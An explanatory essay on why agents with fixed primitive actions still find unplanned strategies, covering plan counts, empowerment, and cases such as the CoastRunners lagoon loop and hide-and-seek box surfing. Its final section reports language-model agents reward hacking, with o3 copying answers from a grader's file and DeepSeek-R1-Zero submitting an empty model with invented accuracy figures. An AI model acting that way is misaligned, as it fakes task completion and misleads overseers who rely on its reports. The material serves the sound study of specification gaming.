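# Fixed primitive actions and open-ended plans in learning agents

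## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent picks one move from a short list, observes what happens, and receives a reward or a penalty. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the behaviour that brings the most reward. For example, an agent playing an old video game may have a joystick and one button, and an agent on a grid may have only left, right, up and down.

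Agents with menus this small still find strategies that nobody planned. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Its menu had no control for circling in the lagoon. The controls, the course, the game's physics and the scoring rule were the same when the agent found this strategy as when training began. Only the agent's use of the controls had changed. The strategy was therefore available from the start in one sense, but in another sense the agent did not have it until it had learned it.

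The phrase "the agent's options" can mean the fixed set of primitive actions, the plans an agent can build from them, the chains of events through which those plans have their effects, or the possibilities the agent is able to find. A claim that is true of the primitive actions may be false of the other three.

### A small grid

A board game for one player is enough to define the terms. Boat Race belongs to a set of test environments that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built for studying unsafe behaviour in simple settings. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version with eight open squares in a ring around a wall:

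| start | → | corner |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| ↑ | wall | ↓ |
| corner | ← | corner |

The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point on every step. The game lasts 20 steps.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. On this board, it is the square the agent occupies and the number of steps left. A *primitive action* is one of the smallest choices the agent's interface offers at a time step, and the *action set* is all of them together. In the environments Leike and colleagues built, the action set is left, right, up and down, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

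The environment's *transition function* gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s. This board involves no chance. "Right" from the start leads to the top arrow with probability 1, and "up" from the start leads nowhere. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for a step. Going right from the start earns 3 − 1 = 2 points, and going back earns −1.

A *plan* is a sequence of primitive actions fixed in advance, such as right, right, down, down, left, left, up, up for one lap. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed so far, such as "always take the clockwise step". On a board without chance, a plan and a policy can produce the same actions. They can differ in another of the 2017 environments, where a supervisor is present at random in half of the games and punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. The agent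 can see whether the supervisor is there, so an agent following a policy can take the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent, while a plan includes the shortcut in every game or in none. The *plan space* is all the plans and policies that an action set allows over a given number of steps.

That number of steps is the *horizon*, which is how far ahead an agent or its designer counts consequences. If the agent stands on the top arrow and looks one step ahead, all four moves lose a point, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. If it looks two steps ahead, it can score −1 + 2 = 1 by walking off the arrow in either direction and then stepping clockwise onto an arrow. Bumping into a wall first would leave it at −2 whatever it does next.

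A *causal route* is the chain of events in the environment by which actions bring about a result. Leike and colleagues give an example in their off-switch environment. To reach its goal, the agent has to pass through a square that, half of the time, freezes it for the rest of the game. Stepping on a button elsewhere on the grid disables this off switch. The action set still contains only left, right, up and down. The effect comes from the transition function, in which the designers connected the button's square to the off switch.

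A key press is likewise a primitive action whose effect depends on the state. In game code that Volokh and Halfond discuss in *Automatic Action Space Specification for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games*, the jump button pushes the character upwards only if the character is standing on the ground. They also point out that game engines do not usually supply a list of the available actions, so a developer has to decide what the agent's set will be. For Atari games, researchers often use all 18 combinations of joystick and button. For a robot arm, they could use motor voltages or much higher-level commands such as "pick up the can". The designer chooses which level to use, and the action set is fixed after that.

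In ordinary speech, an option is any course of action an agent could choose. Reinforcement learning researchers also use "option" to mean a bundle of moves that an agent can choose as one unit. "Composite action" is a less confusing name for such a bundle.

### What the agent knows

According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the learner starts out knowing the possible states and actions but not the transition function or the reward. So when training began, the boat agent knew its controls but had yet to learn what they would do and what would be rewarded.

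A *world model* is an approximation of the transition function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it precisely as a set of estimates P̂(s′ | s, a) with bounded error, |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε. For the Boat Race board, leaving the step counter aside, a world model consists of 32 predictions, one for each combination of 8 squares and 4 moves. A representation of only the current state does not qualify, because it predicts nothing. This definition leaves out knowledge of the reward, whereas the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts estimates of both transitions and rewards as the agent's model. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates the ability to predict what will happen from knowledge of what is rewarded.

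The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes *model-based* algorithms, which use a model of the environment when learning, from *model-free* ones, which search for good policies by trial and error alone, without learning a model.

On the board, a simple model-free agent could keep a table of 32 values, one for each move in each square, estimating the long-run reward that follows. After every step, the agent raises or lowers an entry slightly. It learns good moves this way but stores no prediction of which square comes next. A model-based agent also learns the 32 predictions of where each move leads. It can combine them to work out that a lap takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points before ever walking one. Many systems do both. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a scheme in which experience improves the policy directly and also improves a model that the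 agent then uses to plan.

The label "model-free" describes how engineers built an agent, and it may mislead readers about what the trained agent contains. Richens and colleagues cite mounting evidence that agents trained without an explicit world model learn implicit ones. The definition therefore has to cover world models that an outsider can recover from an agent's behaviour, as well as those the agent stores and consults.

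### Specification gaming

The lagoon strategy was unplanned and unwanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

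Boat Race has the same weakness. No two arrow squares are next to each other, so at most 10 of the 20 steps can land on one, and no policy can earn more than 10 × 3 − 20 = 10 points. Walking clockwise the whole time earns 10 points and completes two and a half laps. Stepping from the start onto the top arrow and back ten times also earns 10 points but completes no laps. So if the designer wants laps, success and failure can receive the same reward. Leike and colleagues handle such cases with a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designer wanted. They call a task a specification problem when the two functions differ.

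Language models also fall into the loop. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models text versions of these grids. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, and continued even after mentioning the oscillation in its written reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from Alibaba, walked proper laps with the same moves available.

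The case is a weaker example of *gaming* than it looks. The prompts left out the objective, and in the run that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the loop began only after step 36 of 50. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 points of visible reward, against 24.07 for the model that did laps, so it was not giving up the intended outcome to get a higher score. The case does show two agents with the same action set behaving quite differently.

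Unplanned strategies can be good. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They trace the bad cases to mistakes in the specification, including assumptions the designer never thought of. An account of how agents acquire new options has to cover both the good and the bad strategies.

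### The argument

The question matters because of a dispute about loopholes. Some argue that an optimiser with fixed decision variables, as in operations research, produces solutions within bounds its designers foresaw, and that AI agents do not. Others reply that game-playing agents also have fixed actions.

Both sides can find support in older writing on AI alignment. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* mentions the idea of restricting a question-answering AI's options so severely that it has little room for strategy. But Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do. Yet the rules of chess completely fix the program's legal moves. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a person can hold all the possibilities in mind. *Rich domain*, a companion entry, attributes the difference to the size and irregularity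 of the search space, and to whether people can use the domain's known mechanics to rule out outcomes.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on why forbidding bad behaviours one at a time tends to fail, goes further and speaks of a policy space that keeps expanding. That is a puzzling thing to say about an agent whose action set and horizon stay put. What is it that expands? One tidy answer is that only the agent's knowledge does:

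1. The action set and the environment together fix every behaviour the agent could carry out.
2. So an agent with a fixed action set never gains a new behaviour. It only finds one that was already possible.
3. Which behaviours it finds depends on which consequences it can predict.
4. So inventing options is having a richer world model.

Step 1 has a simple formal version. Write h for what the agent has observed up to a given moment and π(a | h) for the probability that its policy then picks action a. The probability of a whole course of events is

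P(s₀) · π(a₀ | h₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

and the agent supplies only the π terms. The environment supplies everything else. It has to be the real environment, though, and not the designer's picture of it. Yudkowsky notes that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a competent human, unless it can use the transistors it runs on as a radio and bribe a bystander to interfere. In that case the possibilities always included more than the nine squares.

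In step 2, something counts as "new" only if it was not possible before. By that standard, a pianist with 88 keys never gains a new piece, because every sequence of key presses was possible before anyone composed anything. Someone who accepts the step can still say that the composer did something, and the argument's next two steps are an attempt to identify what.

Step 3 moves from what is possible to what the agent finds, and it depends mostly on the word "predict". An agent that wrongly believes it cannot step backwards off an arrow will not plan the two-square loop. However, a model-free agent could enter the loop by chance and stay in it because it brought reward, without ever predicting the next square. A defender of step 3 could reply that the table of values is a kind of prediction, or that the trained agent holds an implicit world model. The first reply stretches the definition, which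 covers transitions and not rewards, and the second is a factual claim about what trained agents contain.

Step 4 replaces "depends on" with "is". If it holds, then whenever two agents with the same action set in the same environment find different strategies, a difference in their world models explains why. The step would fail if two agents with equally accurate models found different strategies because one searched longer, looked further ahead or pursued a different reward. A defender might count searching longer and looking further ahead as parts of a richer model, but Richens and colleagues' definition covers only the probabilities of single transitions.

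## How many plans a fixed action set allows, and how many differ in outcome

On the Boat Race board, the agent has four moves to choose from at each of 20 steps. That makes 4 × 4 × … × 4 = 4²⁰ plans, or about 1.1 trillion. In general, if |A| is the number of primitive actions and T is the horizon, the number of plans of length T is

|A|^T

A fifth move would multiply the Boat Race total by about 87. Four extra steps would multiply it by 256.

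A policy needs a choice for every state instead of every step. Consider only deterministic policies, which always pick the same action in the same state, and let them depend on nothing but the current state. If there are |S| states, the number of such policies is

|A|^|S|

If an agent's state is just the cell it occupies, four moves on a grid of 25 cells allow 4²⁵, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, deterministic policies.

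These totals do not measure how many different things the agent can do. If the environment involves no chance and the agent always starts in the same cell, each policy produces exactly one sequence of moves. The 25-cell grid has 1,024 times as many policies as 20-step sequences, so many policies must behave identically over those 20 steps, differing only in cells where the agent never makes a move.

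A policy that depends only on the agent's square cannot carry out some plans. On the Boat Race board, it cannot walk one lap and then switch to the two-square loop, because the top arrow requires "right" for the lap and "left" for the loop. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) removes this limit by letting a policy depend on the time step as well. This raises the exponent in the number of policies to |S| × T, so 20 steps on the 25-cell grid allow about 10³⁰¹ deterministic policies. Composite actions add nothing to these totals, since primitive actions alone can always represent the optimal policy (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering Temporal Structure*).

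Atari games allow far more plans. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes the software most researchers use to connect agents to these games. There are 18 actions because the joystick has three positions on each of two axes and the button is either pressed or not. The console draws 60 frames a second. The paper's agents chose an action every five frames, but the later standard is every four, or one decision every fifteenth of a second (*Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, 2016). At that rate, a minute of play contains 900 decisions and allows 18⁹⁰⁰ plans, a number with 1,130 digits.

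The decision rate is a designer's choice, and it changes the total enormously while the joystick stays the same:

| Frames per decision | Decisions a minute | Plans a minute, with 18 actions |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 1 | 3,600 | about 10⁴⁵¹⁹ |
| 4 | 900 | about 10¹¹³⁰ |
| 5 | 720 | about 10⁹⁰⁴ |
| 30 | 120 | about 10¹⁵¹ |

### Different plans with the same result

The 1.1 trillion Boat Race plans end in only eight squares. They earn only 11 different scores, because the agent can enter an arrow square clockwise from 0 to 10 times. A large number of plans therefore does not by itself show that a small action set leaves almost unlimited room for unforeseen behaviour.

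In an even simpler environment, an agent makes 20 moves, each one step left or right, in a corridor too long for it to reach either end. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plans, but the agent's final position depends only on how many moves go right, not on their order. If r moves go right, the agent ends 2r − 20 steps to the right of its starting point. Since r is a whole number from 0 to 20, there are 21 end positions. Of all the plans, 184,756 bring the agent back to where it started, and only one takes it 20 steps to the right.

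If a printer in the corridor adds an L or an R to a strip of paper at every move, the state also includes what is on the strip. Each plan prints a different strip, so the same 1,048,576 plans lead to 1,048,576 different states. With 40 moves, the plain corridor would have 41 end positions, and the corridor with the printer would have about 1.1 trillion end states.

The agent has the same two moves in both corridors. Whether their order affects the outcome depends on the environment's transition function.

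Bellemare and colleagues point out that in only a few Atari games do all 18 actions have different effects at every step. In *Beam Rider*, moving the joystick down does nothing, and pressing the button has no effect while a shot is already in flight. When one of their programs searched ahead, it compared the game states that the 18 actions produced and kept only one action from each group that led to the same state.

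The console's 128 bytes of RAM, or 1,024 bits, also set a limit, because they can hold at most 2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10³⁰⁸ different contents. At 15 decisions a second, the number of plans exceeds that after about 16 seconds. By the end of a minute, the average RAM state would have at least 10⁸²¹ plans leading to it. Including the console's registers in its state would delay the point at which plans outnumber states but not prevent it, because any finite memory has a finite number of states while the number of plans keeps growing.

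Laidlaw and colleagues counted the states that games actually use, rather than estimating an upper limit, with a program that visited every reachable state in 155 deterministic game environments. The totals ranged from tens to tens of millions. One of the environments is *Pong*, cut off after 30 decisions at two decisions a second. The smallest action set in the collection has three actions, and even that would allow about 200 trillion plans. The study left out any Atari version with more than 100 million states, so on average at least two million *Pong* plans lead to each end state.

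But that cut-off biases the collection towards games in which plans merge. Some Atari games passed 100 million states within ten decisions, or about five seconds of play, and were left out. *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is notoriously hard to explore, passed the limit at 20 decisions, so Laidlaw and colleagues could include only a version with 15. A few seconds of play can therefore lead to a very large number of different situations, but the number depends on the game.

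### Measuring the difference

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of how much an agent's actions can do. They were looking for a general-purpose goal for animals and robots, and one of their starting points was the board game Othello, in which players had discovered that it helps to keep many moves available. They argued that counting moves is not enough, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. They instead treated the agent's actions as a message carried by the environment, and measured how much of that message someone could recover from the outcome.

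Some information theory makes this exact. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely possibilities has 3. Let A be a sequence of n actions and S′ what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The *mutual information* between them is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

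This is the uncertainty about the result before anyone knows the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains once they do. *Empowerment* is the largest value this can take over all ways of distributing probability among the action sequences:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Information theorists call such a maximum the *capacity* of a channel. If an agent has two buttons and each turns on a red or a green lamp at random, two results are possible, but knowing which button the agent pressed does not help predict the colour, so empowerment is 0 bits.

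In the two corridors, the actions settle the result completely, so H(S′ | A) = 0 and only H(S′) remains. Entropy is highest when all the results are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, provided that its sensors register the whole state:

- plain corridor: log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits
- corridor with the printer: log₂ 1,048,576 = 20 bits

The maximum in the definition matters in the plain corridor. An agent that chose all plans equally often would get only about 3.2 bits, because many plans finish near the middle. To get 4.4 bits, it would have to choose the one plan that always moves right once every 21 attempts.

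Empowerment can also vary within one environment. Salge, Glackin and Polani's 2013 survey, *Empowerment*, describes a maze of 10 × 10 cells where the agent can step in four directions or stay put. The agent has 3,125 possible five-action plans from any cell. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so those plans reach 11 cells from the worst starting cell and 46 from the best.

Adding movable objects can have a much larger effect. An agent alone on a 6 × 6 grid can be in only 36 places. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) put three blocks on such a grid for the agent to push. After training, its empowerment over 15 actions was equivalent to about 1,200 reachable states, because the blocks' positions also counted.

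A large environment does not by itself give an agent many outcomes it can control. In another of their tests, the agent saw pairs of handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit by one, while the particular images were picked at random from a set of 60,000. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of numbers, and the trained agent's empowerment corresponded to 99.5 states.

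All of these figures depend on which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions feel different to the reader but leave the same page open. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent itself perceives. Salge and colleagues give the example of a grid with a box that the agent can push. Empowerment is higher near the box if the agent senses it, because different paths to the same square can leave the box in different places. If the agent does not sense the box, this advantage disappears, even though the agent's moves still push the box.

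For a designer worried about side effects, the whole state of the environment is a better choice of S′ than what the agent senses, because an agent can damage something it has no sensor for. The designer still has to decide whether to count only the final state or also the path to it. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) treats two sequences of states as different results even when they end in the same place. By that standard, the plain corridor also scores 20 bits, because each plan follows a different path. The boat race needs a similar standard, because its score depends on the route as well as on where the boat ends up.

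The choice can raise the value only up to a limit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a version of empowerment that counts whole paths and shows that it cannot exceed T log₂ |A|, where T is the number of moves and |A| is the number of actions. For 20 moves with two actions, the limit is 20 bits, which the corridor with the printer reaches. How close the agent can get to the limit depends on the environment.

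Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and environment, from the estimate it would calculate using its own world model. This distinction matters for the argument that inventing options is having a richer world model, since better predictions can improve the estimate without changing the number of states the agent can actually reach. Gregor and colleagues add that a possibility is useless to an agent that cannot learn how to realise it. They count only results the agent has learned to produce, and their method uses no world model.

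### Noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, also has a fixed action set, but nobody expects a program to discover a surprising new strategy in it. Two players take turns to mark one of nine squares. If they always played until the board was full, there would be 9! = 362,880 orders of play but only 126 full boards, one for each way to choose the five squares with crosses. Including partly filled boards, at most 6,046 arrangements can arise.

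The number of policies is nevertheless gigantic. The player with the crosses starts on an empty board and may later face any of 72 boards with seven gaps, 756 with five gaps and 1,372 unfinished boards with three. A deterministic policy needs a choice for each of them, so there are

9 × 7⁷² × 5⁷⁵⁶ × 3¹³⁷² ≈ 10¹²⁴⁵

policies. This is more than the number of plans for a minute of Atari. The comparison sets policies against plans and is therefore not quite fair, but a game that children master has no shortage of policies. If sheer numbers created surprise, noughts and crosses would be full of it.

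Tic-tac-toe leaves no room for unforeseen plans because it has few possible boards and its rules are closed. A move fills one square and changes nothing else, so anyone can work out the result of any move. When only one square is left, the player has a single legal move, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Yudkowsky's imagined player that turns its transistors into a radio escapes these limits only by acting in an environment larger than the game.

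Surprise requires results that are hard to work out from the plan. Empowerment does not measure that difficulty, so high empowerment need not mean that surprises are likely. The corridor with the printer has an empowerment of 20 bits, the maximum for 20 two-way moves, but each of its million results is easy to foresee because the strip of paper is just the plan written out. Surprises can also occur where there are few results. The Boat Race board has only 11 possible scores, yet a designer could easily miss the two-square loop.

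Noughts and crosses is safe because someone can check every board and the consequences of each move are obvious. A designer who wants the same assurance for an agent would need an environment with both properties, which a short list of actions does not provide.

### Why reacting beats a plan

The formula |A|^T counts fixed action sequences, but it leaves out an important part of the plan space, the policies that choose each action based on what the agent observes. Suppose a lamp points left or right at random at the start of each step, and the agent falls through the floor unless it moves in that direction. Over 20 steps there are again 1,048,576 fixed sequences. Each has a one-in-two chance of matching the lamp at every step, so an agent following any one of them survives with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. An agent that looks at the lamp and moves the way it points survives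 every time.

The general reason is that choosing after looking is never worse on average than choosing before. If X is what the agent will observe and r(a, X) is how well action a turns out, then

max over a of E[r(a, X)] ≤ E[max over a of r(a, X)]

E[…] is the average over what might happen. On the left, the agent must choose one action for all cases, while on the right it chooses the best action for each case. In the lamp example, the agent's probability of surviving the step is one-half on the left and 1 on the right.

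Still, every sequence of moves the policy makes is also in the list of plans, so on any particular occasion some plan would have made the same moves by luck. The policy adds reliability, and someone who reviewed the million plans one at a time would find none that looked capable of crossing the floor. Similarly, an optimiser that fixes all its decision variables before anything happens produces a plan, whereas an agent that observes as it goes follows a policy, even if both have the same choices at every step.

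A policy that may use every lamp signal so far has two choices for each of 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 possible histories, so there are 2²⁰⁹⁷¹⁵⁰ deterministic policies. Most of them are useless, and the one that always survives needs no memory.

In 2013 Salge and colleagues still expected that allowing for such reactions would make little difference to empowerment in most scenarios, although they knew of one worked example in which feedback increased empowerment. They mostly used plans because plans are far easier to compute with.

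Gregor and colleagues built a grid where the difference is drastic. In its open area, cells where only left and right are safe alternate, like the squares of a chessboard, with cells where only up and down are safe. A wrong move sends the agent to a far corner from which it rarely escapes. Even a safe move sometimes leaves the agent where it was, so an agent that follows a plan without looking soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact empowerment of plans one to six steps long and found that it fell in the open area as the plans got longer. An agent that sought high empowerment by this measure would avoid the area and stay in a narrow passage connected to it. Agents that looked before each move learned to move around in the open area safely.

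They found the same pattern in ordinary grids where the environment pushes the agent in a random direction after each step. The last two columns give the approximate number of different states that trained agents could reliably reach:

| Environment | Width in cells | Steps | Following a plan | Reacting |
|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Open grid | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid | 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
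| Four rooms | 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms | 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

These numbers come from trained agents, so they may be lower than the best possible plans and policies could achieve. The gap widens with the size of the grid, as expected if small errors add up along a plan. Without the random pushes, a trained agent in the largest four-room grid could reach about 403 states.

Salge and colleagues' expectation holds in environments without randomness, since an agent that knows its starting point and can predict every result learns nothing new by looking again. Laidlaw and colleagues note that many standard test environments are deterministic. The usual Atari games are deterministic once one of 30 starting states has been picked, so an agent can succeed from each one by memorising a sequence of joystick moves. Some later experimenters removed this weakness by randomly repeating actions.

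## Unplanned strategies found with fixed controls, and the causal routes they used

A causal diagram can show how ordinary moves lead to a result that nobody planned, whereas counting plans and outcomes shows only how many possibilities an action set allows. The diagram starts with the agent's controls and ends with the reward, and each arrow means "brings about". In the cases below, the agent took a different route from the one its designers had in mind.

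### A boat race without a finish

In the motorboat racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, but gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player was racing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing skill.

The action set was the game's ordinary controls, and the agent learned by reinforcement learning on the score. OpenAI's account does not list the keys or name the algorithm. The agent circled in the lagoon, timing each pass to reach the three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still 20 per cent higher on average than that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

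```
intended   controls → boat follows course → hits targets → score
                              ↓
                        finishes race

taken      controls → boat circles in lagoon → hits three targets → score
                              ↑                        ↓
                              └──── targets reappear ──┘
```

A player who races normally follows the course, which leads both to the targets and to the finish. But finishing does not affect the points, so an agent that can hit targets some other way loses no points by never reaching the finish. OpenAI's researchers had missed that the layout of the targets allowed this.

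They suggested several remedies, including having the agent learn from human demonstrations, since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. An agent trained this way would have had the same controls and the same course.

### Two ways to score in Q*bert

In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the player's character hops around a pyramid of platforms, avoiding enemies, and completes a level by changing the colour of every platform. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this and seven other Atari games. The agents saw the screen and chose joystick movements, holding each one for four frames in most games.

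The training method was an evolution strategy, a kind of search that dates from the 1970s. A neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, θ, picks the joystick movements. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 variants of the network by adding random noise to those numbers, plays one game with each variant, and selects the 50 with the highest scores. It then shifts the network towards a weighted average of the successful changes:

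θ ← θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the random change that scored best, ε₂ is the next best, and so on. The weights w are larger for better scores, and σ sets the step size. The algorithm uses only the final score of each game. It does not predict the next screen or estimate which individual moves were good.

One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then began jumping from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points within the time allowed, but the game did not advance to the second round. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why this bug occurred.

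The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested each trained network in 30 games, which began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. The network that had found the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 games. The best of their three *Q\*bert* training runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, about what eight games near a million points and 22 games of a few thousand would give. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

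Another agent stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy brought enough points to earn an extra one, so it could do the same thing again.

```
intended   joystick → changes platforms → level complete → next level → points

bug        joystick → level complete → certain jumps → ? → blinking → points

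baiting    joystick → jumps off edge → enemy follows and dies → points
                            ↑                                     ↓
                            └──────────── extra life ─────────────┘
```

The question mark stands for a link in the causal route that the researchers had not identified and training had not revealed. The algorithm only needed some variant of the network to follow the route by chance and score well. By contrast, every link in the baiting loop is an ordinary rule of the game. The loop also depended on a training choice by Chrabaszcz and colleagues. They let each game continue after the agent's first death because they wanted to allow strategies that span several lives. If they had ended the game there, the agent could not have scored any more points after jumping off the edge.

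The same method often found nothing clever. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the agent in most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out, even though the joystick controls allowed it to go back up for air at any time.

### Hide-and-seek on top of a box

The first two experiments used games written by someone else, but Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) built their own for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, an agent can push itself along two axes, turn, grab the closest object, and lock an object in place. Only members of the team that locked an object can unlock it.

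A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent, and nobody earns a reward during that time. After that, the hiders receive 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents that go too far outside the play area lose 10. Agents receive no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

The agents trained by self-play, which means that their opponents learned along with them. The algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard method that adjusts a policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. Six strategies appeared in turn:

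| Games played | New strategy |
|:--|:--|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

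Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted the chasing and the fort building, but not the box riding. In OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, they wrote that they had not known their environment supported some of the strategies.

The strategy called *box surfing* works because an agent can apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground. A seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp and uses the ramp to climb onto the box. It then grabs the box under its feet and pushes itself forwards, and the box moves with it. When the seeker reaches the shelter, it jumps inside.

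```
expected   push → seeker moves over the floor → sees hider → reward

taken      push → seeker drags box to locked ramp → climbs onto box
                → holds box and pushes itself → box slides to shelter
                → seeker jumps in → sees hider → reward
```

A box-surfing seeker still earns its reward by finding the hiders, which is the intended outcome, whereas the boat in the race could earn reward without reaching the finish line. Whether box surfing counts as specification gaming therefore depends on whether the designer only wanted seekers to succeed or also wanted them to move in a physically realistic way. Baker and colleagues classed it as an exploit of small inaccuracies in the environment, along with hiders fleeing the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

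Conditions other than the action set affected how many of the six strategies appeared. With random walls, training reached all six, but with no walls and everything else fixed, it reached only two. In the standard environment, training that used 64,000 short stretches of play for each update reached the strategy of locking the ramps, but training that used 8,000 or 16,000 never did. During training, a separate network estimated future rewards with a view of the whole environment. When Baker and colleagues limited that network to what the agents could see, training never got beyond the use of ramps.

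They wrote that the strategy space in this environment is "inherently bounded" and will probably not go beyond the six stages. It must be bounded, because the game has a fixed length and a computer represents it with finite precision. But even though they had designed the environment, their earlier guess about where the strategies would stop was wrong.

### Language models with a fixed set of tools

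More recent cases involve language models that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models the same three tools: a command line, a Python interpreter and a way to read and write files. The agents had no network access and 15 minutes for each task. Their tools were fixed, but the size of their action set depends on what counts as a primitive action. The set is enormous if each whole command counts as one action, and it is the model's fixed vocabulary if each word fragment the model writes counts as one.

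One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for entries that met certain conditions and write out their ID numbers. Solving it as intended took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file that the grading program used, and copied the answers from it in two calls.

```
intended   commands → reads and filters log → correct numbers → passes

taken      commands → finds grader's file → copies correct numbers → passes
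```

When Thaman removed access to the grader's file, the same agent solved the task honestly.

In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission and worked out that the checker never loaded the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented but plausible accuracy figures. This differs from how the *Q\*bert* agent found its bug, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero predicted what the checker would accept before it tried anything.

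Across the benchmark, the proportion of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same basic architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. Thaman notes that the two models' later training also differed in other ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers eight settings, five of which did not involve coding, and also reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate of exploits. All the models tested used exploits in most of the settings.

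The rates depend heavily on the test. Claude models had the lowest rates in the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, but a Claude Opus model had the highest rate of the seven agents in *BAITBENCH* (2026), at 76 per cent, compared with 57 per cent overall. *BAITBENCH* plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two language models to judge which improvements are illegitimate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses a stricter method on 89 command-line tasks, with markers that an agent can obtain only by opening forbidden material. Every hack it records is genuine, but it misses other kinds of hacks, so its rates are lower bounds.

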